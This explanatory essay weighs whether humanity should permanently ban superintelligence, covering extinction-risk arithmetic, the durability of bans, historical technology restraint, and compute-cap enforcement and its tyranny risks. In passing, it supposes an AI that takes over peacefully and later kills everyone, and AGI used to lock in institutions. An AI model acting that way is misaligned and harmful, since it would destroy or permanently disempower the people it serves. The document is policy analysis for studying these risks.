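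Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk may prefer to forgo it if the chance of extinction can't be reduced to zero. Unlimited gains in well-being can reverse this result, but even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

Jones's formula doesn't include a background risk of extinction that AI could remove. With γ at 2, growth of 10% and no change in the ordinary death rate, adding a background risk of 0.1% a year that AI would end raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 10%. Adding one of 1% a year raises it to about 38%. So even someone who cares little about becoming richer might accept a considerable transition risk if superintelligence would end other dangers and nothing else could.

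### A future that is short anyway

A high background risk seems to make it more urgent to build a superintelligence that could protect people, but it also shortens the expected future, which leaves less to protect. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this second effect to challenge the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He argues that pessimism about risk usually weakens the case for reducing it.

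In a summary of Thorstad's later paper on the subject, Harris (2023) describes a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, humanity can expect four more centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to only 4.5, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century. If the risk is 2%, humanity can expect 49 more centuries, and halving this century's risk again adds only half a century.

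Thorstad's challenge also applies to superintelligence. If people would face a 20% risk each century whether or not they built it, they would probably die out long before they could settle the galaxy, and forgoing it would lose only the value it could add over a few centuries. To have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk below one in a billion a year, and a risk of 0.1% a year is more than a million times too high.

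Bostrom's estimates of a vast future therefore require the danger to fall almost to zero and stay there. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none convincing. People might become wiser, but he doubts they would become cooperative or patient enough. They might settle other planets, but that would give little protection against engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. He thinks Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve is the best of the three, but he has two objections. In the 2020 model, danger comes from consumption, when new technology is the more likely cause, and real governments may not choose the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes technology the cause of the danger, which answers the first objection but not the second.

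Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth possibility, that superintelligence itself could end the danger. One reader complained that this was the main reason most people expected the risk to fall. Another thought it was wishful thinking to expect AI to remove nearly all risk forever. This reader calculated that an AI that permanently halved a 20% risk per century would only increase the expected future from four centuries to nine. If a century is equally valuable with or without AI, that increase would still justify a transition risk of up to about 56%. But forgoing superintelligence would then not deprive humanity of billions of years.

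Giving up superintelligence would deprive humanity of a very long future only if superintelligence would make people almost perfectly safe and nothing else could. If ordinary politics and technology could also end the danger, people might still have a very long future without superintelligence. If nothing could end the danger, they would not have had such a future even with it.

### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

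Wei Dai, another commenter on Harris's summary, thinks the risk probably would fall once humanity reached technological maturity. People could then build defences against every known danger, and no new inventions would surprise them. A high risk would remain only if some danger had no defence, or had one too expensive to build, and Dai doubts that such a danger exists.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also worked on AI, is less confident. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he worries that science will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or a small group cheaply do catastrophic damage to humanity, such as a way for anyone to make a deadly virus at home. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he points out that an atomic bomb would have sounded impossible to anyone who knew no nuclear physics,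 since one destroyed a city by bringing together two pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry.

Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of these recipes. Making it obedient would not solve the problem, because it would also obey the wrong people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, would have been far more dangerous with an obedient superintelligence. He therefore thinks the amount of power a superintelligence gives the people who control it matters more than whether people can control it.

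This is a serious objection to the hope that one successful launch would make humanity safe. But ordinary scientists might also find a recipe for ruin during a long ban, with no superintelligence to help with defences. Nielsen admits that his expectation rests largely on scientific intuition. He adds that if superintelligence were not coming soon, he would probably leave the wider dangers of science to future generations, since people have coped surprisingly well with such problems so far. So on his view, the wait is probably less dangerous than the arrival of superintelligence.

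Whether a recipe leads to ruin can depend on which technologies people develop first. A pathogen does little harm if everyone is already immune to it. A superintelligence might make people much safer if its owners used it to build defences before others could use it to build weapons, but it might not if anybody could use it for any purpose. If no defence against a recipe were possible, people could protect themselves only by preventing the research that led to it or by stopping everyone from using it. Superintelligence might make the necessary surveillance possible, but that surveillance would also give enormous power to whoever ran it.

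The superintelligence might also remain dangerous after launch. Growiec and Prettner describe cases in which AI takes over peacefully and kills everyone only later, after learning something new or gaining a new ability. A launch that seemed successful could therefore leave a continuing risk of extinction from the AI itself. If the superintelligence halved the total yearly risk of extinction, it would double humanity's expected survival time, so people who wanted to maximize that time should accept a transition risk of up to 50%. If it doubled the yearly risk, they shouldn't launch it even if the transition carried no risk.

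## Whether a ban could last forever

The case against a ban depends heavily on how likely the ban is to become permanent, and some people doubt that any ban could. In January 2024 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum posting as H.F. published *Why can't we accept the human condition as it existed in 2010?* The post defended a future of 10,000 years or more in which people never develop AGI, never upload their minds and still die within about a century of birth. H.F. asked readers to set aside whether this was practical. On 15 January H.F. added a note saying that the discussion had persuaded them that permanently stalling technology was unrealistic and that even a long pause in AI was doubtful. H.F. was only about 60% confident that indefinite delay was politically impossible.

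Others reject the idea that advanced AI is bound to arrive. According to Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the most common reply to people who want to stop AGI is that it is too useful not to build. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, answers that people choose which technologies to build and have sometimes refused dangerous ones. He wants people to seriously discuss "not right now, or maybe ever" as an option. But a society that can refuse a technology for fifty years may not be able to refuse it forever. Anyone who thinks AGI is too useful not to build also has little reason to fear that a ban will be permanent.

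### The instability argument

Bostrom made the general case against permanent plateaus in 2013. He pictures humanity's level of technology as lying within a band between the minimum people need to survive and technological maturity. Wars, disasters and discoveries keep moving civilisation up or down, and over a long enough period it will probably leave the band at the top or bottom. He compares the present to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or in space for a very long time, but one that burns just enough fuel to hover will eventually crash.

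The argument gives no timescale, so it is compatible with a plateau of a hundred thousand years. It is also weaker if somebody works to keep civilisation inside the band. A thermostat can keep a house within a few degrees for decades by correcting every change in temperature. A worldwide regime that blocked new technology would do something similar, and the plateau could last as long as the regime did.

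Rivalry between states is one reason to expect such a regime to fail. Suppose ten countries could build superintelligence, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of deciding to do so. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten hold back for a century is about 13%. In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman argued that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies if they took the danger seriously, but that they would need much greater conviction to stop while competing with each other.

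Matthew Barnett disputed this picture of a race. A factory can profit while its neighbours suffer the pollution, but anyone whose AI caused human extinction would die too. In his view, companies go ahead because they disagree about the risk, not because each gains by cheating. If he is right, governments that agreed about the danger would have little reason to break a ban. But they would have to keep agreeing through every change of leadership, because a single government able to build advanced AI could end the ban for everyone if it became optimistic enough about the risk.

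Few governments are currently capable of building advanced AI. Borretti, in *On Inevitability*, points out that only the United States and China are really in the race, whereas Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons. Cheaper computing would add competitors. If the price of computation halved every three years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100 in seventy years. Bostrom mentions the extreme case, in which a pause holds until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it.

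But progress might not continue at that pace under a ban. Heninger (2023), in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, expects research on better algorithms to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talented people move to other industries. A ban that covered advanced chip factories would slow hardware progress too.

People's values may also change. The medieval Church forbade lending at interest for centuries, but merchants found ways around the rule as trade grew, and by the nineteenth century the Church had largely stopped enforcing it. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that a lasting ban on advanced AI would need either continuing political urgency or a moral consensus that the technology is deeply dangerous. They warn that if governments banned companies from using powerful AI but still allowed research, investors would keep funding the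 research, and the temptation to lift the ban would grow with each improvement.

### The arithmetic of survival

A small yearly chance that a ban ends adds up quickly. If the chance is 1% each year, the ban has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 0.07% or less. For a billion years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 1.4 billion or less.

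These calculations assume that the ban is equally fragile every year, and that we know how fragile it is. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the regime enforcing the ban is truly locked in, so that nothing will ever remove it, and a 95% chance that the ban is fragile and has a 1% chance of ending each year. The probability that it lasts t years is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99^t

This never falls below 5%, however large t is.

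| Years | Chance of lasting if certainly fragile | Chance of lasting with a 5% chance of lock-in | Chance it is locked in, if it has lasted this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 62% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 10% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5% | 99.9% |

The possibility of lock-in hardly affects the chance that a ban lasts fifty years, but it accounts for nearly all of the chance that a ban lasts a thousand. People living under a ban would also find it hard to tell whether it was locked in or fragile. After a century, they should still think it was probably fragile.

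Whether a 5% chance of permanence is too high depends on how much the ban reduces the transition risk. If it cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, the highest acceptable chance of permanence is about 11%, as calculated earlier, so 5% would be acceptable. If it cuts the risk from 5% to 2.5%, the limit is about 2.6%, so 5% would be too high. Even if bans are usually fragile, people still need to know how likely the rare permanent ones are.

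Bans can last a long time even if none is locked in. Suppose a ban's yearly chance of ending is 10%, 1% or 0.1%, and we consider the three equally likely. The ban then has about a 12% chance of lasting a thousand years, almost entirely because its yearly chance of ending may be only 0.1%. If that chance were known to be 3.7%, the average of the three, the ban would almost certainly end within two centuries.

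A lapsed ban might also come back. If, after half of all lapses, governments reimposed the ban before anybody built superintelligence, the chance of going a thousand years without superintelligence would rise from 0.004% to about 0.7%. That is still small, because somebody would only need to build superintelligence during one lapse.

A ban is also permanent if humanity dies out before lifting it. If the yearly chance that the ban ends is 1% and the yearly background risk of extinction is 0.1%, extinction would come first about 9% of the time. This is the downward exit in Bostrom's argument, and humanity can lose its future this way even if the ban is unstable. A calculation that already subtracts background risk would count it twice if it also included this 9% in the chance that the ban never ends.

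### How a ban could become permanent

Bostrom describes a pause that people accept as brief but that then "calcifies into a de facto permaban". One way this could happen is repeated postponement. He gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by something like 50% a minute. People approaching the date for launching superintelligence might likewise choose "not today" each time.

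Advanced AI could be postponed repeatedly without anyone being inconsistent. The people who decide might always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few decades for better safety. By then, people as young as they were would have taken over, with their own reasons to wait.

In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the delay couldn't last forever as long as safety research kept reducing the risk. Each generation would accept the same level of risk, and the actual risk would eventually fall below it. Endless delay is more plausible if research stalls while people keep expecting it to resume, or if each generation demands more safety than the last, as later generations may well do if they are richer.

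Stigma could stop people from considering whether to lift a ban. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that comes from a mass movement against the very idea of superintelligence. Sterri and Skjelbred favour a mass movement, and hope that workers who lose their jobs to AI will organise across borders to demand a ban. They concede that such a movement might also stigmatise or forbid alignment research, which would stop the work most likely to make superintelligence safe.

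A taboo of this kind already affects geoengineering, which is large-scale intervention in the climate, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), which draws largely on Heninger's case studies, reports that opponents of experiments object that nobody has shown the technique to be safe. But researchers lack evidence of its safety partly because opponents have prevented even small experiments.

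The same taboo shows that a stigma can weaken quickly. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Scientific communities are small, and a few respected people can change what their colleagues consider acceptable to study.

Regulators can also keep a restriction in place after the reasons for it have weakened. AI Impacts observes that the public blames officials who approve something that goes wrong, but hardly ever blames them for rejecting something that would have gone well. Officials therefore have more reason to refuse than to approve. In the United States, safety oversight has made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants, so they lost the chance to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high costs further discouraged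 building.

Competition usually limits these effects. If the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A moratorium imposed by one government can last longer, but other countries can continue development. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. After Portugal turned down Columbus, he could ask Spain, but when Ming officials ended China's ocean voyages, its admirals had no other Chinese government to approach. A single authority has no rivals to pressure it into ending a ban, though its own officials and citizens could still change their minds.

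### Whether permanent control requires advanced AI

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could help an institution last longer by removing most of the weaknesses that brought down past regimes. Those regimes fell because rulers died and their successors wanted different things, because officials or soldiers rebelled, or because foreigners conquered them. A computer can store a detailed record of an institution's goals, make many copies and correct any errors, so the goals need not drift from one generation to the next. AI systems that shared those goals could replace the officials and soldiers who might rebel.

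They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim this would be technically possible, but don't predict that anyone will do it. The claim assumes that engineers can make AGI reliably pursue the goals they give it.

Their argument makes a permanent ban on all advanced AI look less likely, because the most reliable way to enforce it forever would be to use the technology it forbids. Without AGI, a regime would depend on people, who age, disagree and sometimes rebel. The surveillance and neurochemical manipulation Bostrom suggests might partly make up for this, but people would still have to run the system, and their successors might want superintelligence.

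A ban on superintelligence alone is different because it might leave the authorities with AI of roughly human ability, and an institution staffed by millions of loyal copies of that AI could be very hard to remove. But its founders could trust those copies for a million years only if they had solved much of the alignment problem, which was the main reason for banning superintelligence. They might still keep the ban because they disliked superintelligence for other reasons or feared losing power to it.

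Heninger doubts that force makes institutions last. He argues that a police state will not last if even its elite stop believing in it, so a less powerful institution that is better at winning people's belief has a better chance of lasting a thousand years. The Catholic Church has outlasted every empire that existed when it began. But it has changed many of its rules, including its rule on charging interest, and a permanent ban requires one particular rule to survive.

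### Technologies people have refused

Historical cases give some evidence of how long restraint can last. In the table, a technology's value means its value to the people who could have pursued it.

| Technology | How long restraint lasted | What ended it | How tempting it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | From the early 1600s to the 1850s | The arrival of foreign warships | Slightly, while Japan was at peace |
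| New nuclear power plants in the United States | 35 years between construction starts | New projects, with government support | Moderately; society gained more than builders did |
| Biological weapons | Since 1975 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union cheated | Slightly, for states with better weapons |
| Human cloning | Since the late 1990s | Still in force | Slightly |

Japan's case lasted longest, though its rulers restricted guns more than they outlawed them. From the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa government closely controlled gunmaking and ordered fewer guns, while many farmers kept theirs to protect their crops. The country was largely at peace and had little contact with foreign powers, so its rulers had little need for better weapons. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed rapidly. Sharpe takes this as a warning that a country acting alone will fall behind.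 A worldwide ban on superintelligence could not end this way, because no country would be outside it.

Heninger's main example is nuclear power. After 1978, the United States completed no newly started reactor until 2023. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that this would happen might have expected the cause to be a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger admits in a note that the comparison is a little unfair, because 1978 is when work started on one plant and 2023 is when another, started in 2013, was completed. In 1973 the government expected nuclear power to supply more than half of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about a fifth since the late 1980s.

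This is good evidence that ordinary regulation can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but much weaker evidence about a ban, because the United States kept running its existing reactors and other countries kept building new ones. Demand can also revive an industry. The growth of AI has given companies a reason to return to nuclear power, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart. AI Impacts notes that twice as many nuclear plants might be about twice as dangerous, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, so restraint as incomplete as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

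The treaty against biological weapons has lasted more than fifty years, but the Soviet Union's secret programme shows that a ban can stay in force while a major power violates it. A secret superintelligence project would be far more tempting than a biological weapons programme, since germs are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own population.

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have done it. Sharpe attributes this partly to moral revulsion and partly to the long wait for results, since a cloned child takes as long as any other to grow up. A similar taboo failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. His experiment put a few children at risk, but a single violation of a ban on superintelligence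 could have irreversible consequences for humanity.

None of these technologies was as tempting as superintelligence might be. Nobody has used geoengineering on a large scale, even though AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But its benefits would be spread across the world, and it is unclear who could profit from them. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, expect to earn a great deal from their products.

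Most of the evidence also covers too short a period. Heninger says it mainly concerns global pauses of about fifty years, which makes it useful for thinking about a century but not a thousand years. A restriction with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years. If the yearly chance of ending is 0.1%, the chance of lasting fifty years is 95%. Fifty years of success is therefore weak evidence of which kind a restriction is, even though the second kind is thousands of times more likely to last a millennium.

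Lists of such cases are also biased, though not all in one direction. One reader complained that Heninger had left out bans that failed. The American prohibition of alcohol, for example, lasted only thirteen years, partly because people could make it at home. By contrast, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a 2022 essay for a legal forum, argues that we probably underestimate how often people have held back, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. Sharpe notes that several of the best-known agreements were made between 1963 and 1975, when international politics may have been unusually favourable to them.

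## What enforcing an indefinite ban would take, and its dangers

Most technologies that people have refused needed little policing, because few people badly wanted them. Many companies and governments want superintelligence, so a worldwide ban would need inspectors who could find the computers capable of building it, check what the owners were doing with them, and stop anyone who broke the rules.

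At first inspectors could focus on large data centres, because companies train the strongest AI systems on many thousands of specialised chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and perhaps eventually home computers, unless governments also policed the research.

### How quickly AI gets cheaper to build

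Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four measurements and estimates that AI efficiency improves about 2.5 times a year, so a task that needs 100 units of computing this year would need 40 next year. Half the weight in this average goes to the cost of running AI models, whereas most proposed limits apply to training them. But the estimate for training language models is similar, at 2.7 times a year, since the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023.

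Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports gains of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly newer models matched abilities that earlier ones already had. Some of the recent gains come from better training data, which stronger models can help produce. A ban would reduce that help by stopping work on stronger models.

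Algorithms may also improve much more slowly on small computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that for training runs of about 10^16 operations, algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient in a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times. Most of the gain at larger scales came from a single new design, the transformer, which current language models use. A computing limit might therefore work well for years and then fail suddenly when somebody finds a better design.

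### A fixed limit over ten years

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the paper's assumption for continued research, they will be about 59,000 times (3^10) as efficient after ten years. If the limit hasn't changed, a legal training run could then produce a system that would take 6 × 10^28 operations today, roughly 3,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

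The lower threshold would fail sooner. It is a hundredth of the upper one, so in a little over four years, people could match today's largest legal training run without permission.

The treaty would also let people keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. In 2025 a cluster of that size cost about $500,000. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster needs about four years to perform 10^24 operations. The table shows how long it would need ten years from now to produce a system as capable as today's limit allows.

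| Improvement in algorithms | Total after ten years | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale estimate | 20 times | 5 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 2.5 times a year | 9,500 times | 10^20 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 times a year | 59,000 times | 1.7 × 10^19 | 35 minutes |
| 10 times a year | 10 billion times | 10^14 | A hundredth of a second |

Nobody could train a capable language model in a hundredth of a second, so the rate of improvement in the last row can't continue for ten years, and even the threefold rate may not. But at the slowest rate in the table, a cluster that a small company could afford would need only ten weeks. Faster chips would shorten all these times.

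Governments could keep lowering the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that many call for regular revisions. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Wasil borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and proposed that member countries meet at least once a year to review the limit. But with each reduction, inspectors would have to find more computers, including smaller ones.

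### Frontier abilities on ordinary hardware

Running an AI model takes far less hardware than training it. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, though many of these downloadable models need more than a home computer.

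These figures mean that a ban has to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes training it, though not that someone could build a superintelligence at home. If copies of a dangerous system were already circulating, inspectors would need to know what people were running on their own machines, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive than controlling training.

### Finding the chips

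Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Anyone who owned more than the permitted number would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to these facilities, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how a chip was being used. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to prevent smuggling.

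The United States and China would form the first executive council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use unspecified "other means" to disrupt the work. Yudkowsky was more explicit in a 2023 article for *Time*, arguing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Such a strike on a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that makes delaying advanced AI dangerous.

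Large data centres can feasibly be found because their cooling equipment is hard to disguise, but finding every chip is much harder. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but have matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

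Governments could learn more than researchers who rely on public sources, but they would have little room for error. A thousand hidden chips as fast as an H100 would be only about one in 20,000 of the world's stock, yet they could perform 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the threshold falls, because a small cluster can fit in an ordinary-looking building.

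### Policing research

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. For training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Some are meant to uncover secret projects, and others to monitor known research organisations, check how declared chips are used, or stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The list covers only the most promising methods, and some would intrude on privacy or need further development.

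A limit on computing might also slow research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most important new algorithms took large amounts of computing to develop and test. If that remains true, researchers restricted to small computers would make fewer breakthroughs, and the limit would stay effective longer than the table suggests. But a different approach to AI might need much less computing from the start.

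Existing AI makes research harder to police. As Tadepalli notes, companies already report that their models speed up their own AI research. A secret project might therefore need only a few skilled people and enough chips to run thousands of copies of an existing model. Interviewing all the world's leading researchers would not reveal what those copies were doing. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it.

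### Surveillance as protection

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the best-known argument for much stronger control. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most technologies so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one by luck.

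Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes and to cooperate globally, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom considered giving up technology in general unpromising, and discussed better policing and global governance instead.

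As an extreme example, Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI checks the recordings and alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. If this cost $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's income. He wasn't recommending the system, and he acknowledged that it could make tyranny more likely. He had already warned in the notes to his 2013 paper that strong social control might itself lead to permanent stagnation or tyranny.

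Surveillance on this scale makes sense only if almost anyone could cause a catastrophe in private. Superintelligence doesn't yet pose that kind of danger, because the chips needed to build it are expensive and mostly in large buildings. But if algorithms kept improving until a home computer was enough, the argument for monitoring data centres would also apply to homes.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to prevent, because oppression can make people hate humanity enough to want to destroy it. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, and somebody could build a dangerous superintelligence out of ambition alone. Ćirković would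 rather work out in advance which lines of research lead to black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, so that governments could restrict that research instead of watching everybody.

### Tyranny that lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan examined how long such a tyranny might last in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He too saw the death of rulers as a weakness of past regimes: the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after less zealous leaders replaced Stalin and Mao. He thought new technology could remove this weakness even without AGI, for example by extending rulers' lives.

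Totalitarian states also had to compete with freer countries, which their citizens could envy and sometimes escape to. A world government would have no such competition. Caplan therefore worried that exaggerated fears of catastrophe might persuade people to create one. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admitted that this was largely guesswork, and it isn't an estimate of what a ban on superintelligence would cause. His explanation is more useful than his number because it implies that a safe enforcement regime should still allow changes of leadership and leave countries independent of one another.

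Lasting tyranny might also be much worse than a comfortable plateau. If a permanent pause meant a tyranny as bad as success would be good, the highest acceptable chance of the pause becoming permanent would fall from about 11% to about 5%, assuming the pause cuts the transition risk from 20% to 10%.

### Three kinds of pause

How much power a pause creates depends on who imposes it. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares a leading company voluntarily giving up some of its lead, one government imposing a moratorium, and countries agreeing to an international prohibition.

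| Kind of pause | What tends to end it | Power it creates | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's voluntary pause | A rival catches up | Almost none | Too short to make AI safe |
| National moratorium | A change of policy, or progress abroad | New powers for one government | Military programmes and abuse of power |
| Global prohibition | Members agree to end it, or enforcement fails | International inspection and enforcement | Permanent relinquishment or global tyranny |

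Bostrom finds the voluntary pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority. But the leading company could currently gain only a few months this way, and safety research might take decades.

A government that imposed a national moratorium might exempt its own armed forces. The most advanced AI would then move into military programmes with less public oversight, and a leader could use it to seize power. An international prohibition without such exemptions would avoid this danger, but it would need the strongest enforcement. If enforcement were weak, AI development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

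Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. This would take far less enforcement power than a permanent ban because nobody would have to find every small cluster. But a secret project could gain on both countries during the pause, so the pause would have to be short.

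### Replies to the fear of tyranny

Supporters of a ban answer that enforcing it wouldn't require watching everyone, because inspectors could control the supply of advanced chips from a small number of places. Making these chips takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. This reply is strong for the next few years but weaker over several decades, because more countries could learn to make advanced chips and better algorithms could make older chips dangerous.

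Arms control offers some encouragement too. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START agreements on nuclear weapons. Inspectors have monitored reactors and counted missiles for decades without putting cameras in people's homes. But they have sometimes failed. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from them before 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. The world survived those failures, but a single secret superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone. An AI ban would also get harder to enforce over time, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

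Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers their proposed treaty would give them. But they argue that unrestrained AI is more likely to produce tyranny, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give perhaps one to ten people control over the most powerful technology in history. They would limit these powers to specific tasks and have several countries supervise their use.

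This is a good reason to restrain AI, but it doesn't show that an indefinite global ban is the safest way to do it. The treaty would let governments keep using existing AI, which can already help them search through recordings and messages. A regime that stopped AI from advancing could therefore still use it for surveillance.

### Mild and strong enforcement

Supporters of a permanent ban face a dilemma. A mild regime that inspected only large data centres would threaten few people's freedom, but hidden projects and better algorithms would gradually defeat it. A regime that searched for small clusters, controlled research and monitored home computers might last much longer, but it could threaten humanity's future more than the ban's failure would.

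Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction. A mild enforcement regime gives researchers time to reduce this to 12%, but has a 1% chance of making the ban permanent. A strong regime gives them enough time to reduce the risk to 5%, but has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If extinction, a permanent ban and permanent tyranny all count as total losses, the chance of success is 80% without a ban, about 87% with the mild regime and about 86% with the strong one. If the initial risk were 90% and fell in the same proportions, the chances would be 10%, 46% and 70%. People who think superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone therefore have much more reason to accept strong enforcement.

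Dividing power among rival countries would make tyranny less likely. The United States and China could inspect each other without creating a world government, and their citizens could still compare two systems. National legislatures could also let inspection powers expire unless they voted to renew them. But each of these protections would add another way to end the ban, so they appeal more to people who want superintelligence delayed than to people who never want anyone to build it.

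Another option, which Scher and colleagues mention, is to decommission AI chips and the factories that supply them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Inspectors would have to watch for new chip factories, which are very hard to hide, and could leave private life largely alone. This comes closest to escaping the dilemma, because people would give up wealth and useful technology instead of freedom. But they would lose many of AI's benefits to medicine and science, and the computers they kept might still become dangerous if algorithms improved enough.

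A ban lasting ten or twenty years could probably avoid the dilemma if governments started while chips were still scarce and used the time to make superintelligence safer. No known arrangement would clearly avoid it for a ban meant to last for centuries. Such a ban would need an authority that every later generation obeyed on this one question but could still remove from power, and people who could remove the authority could also end the ban.
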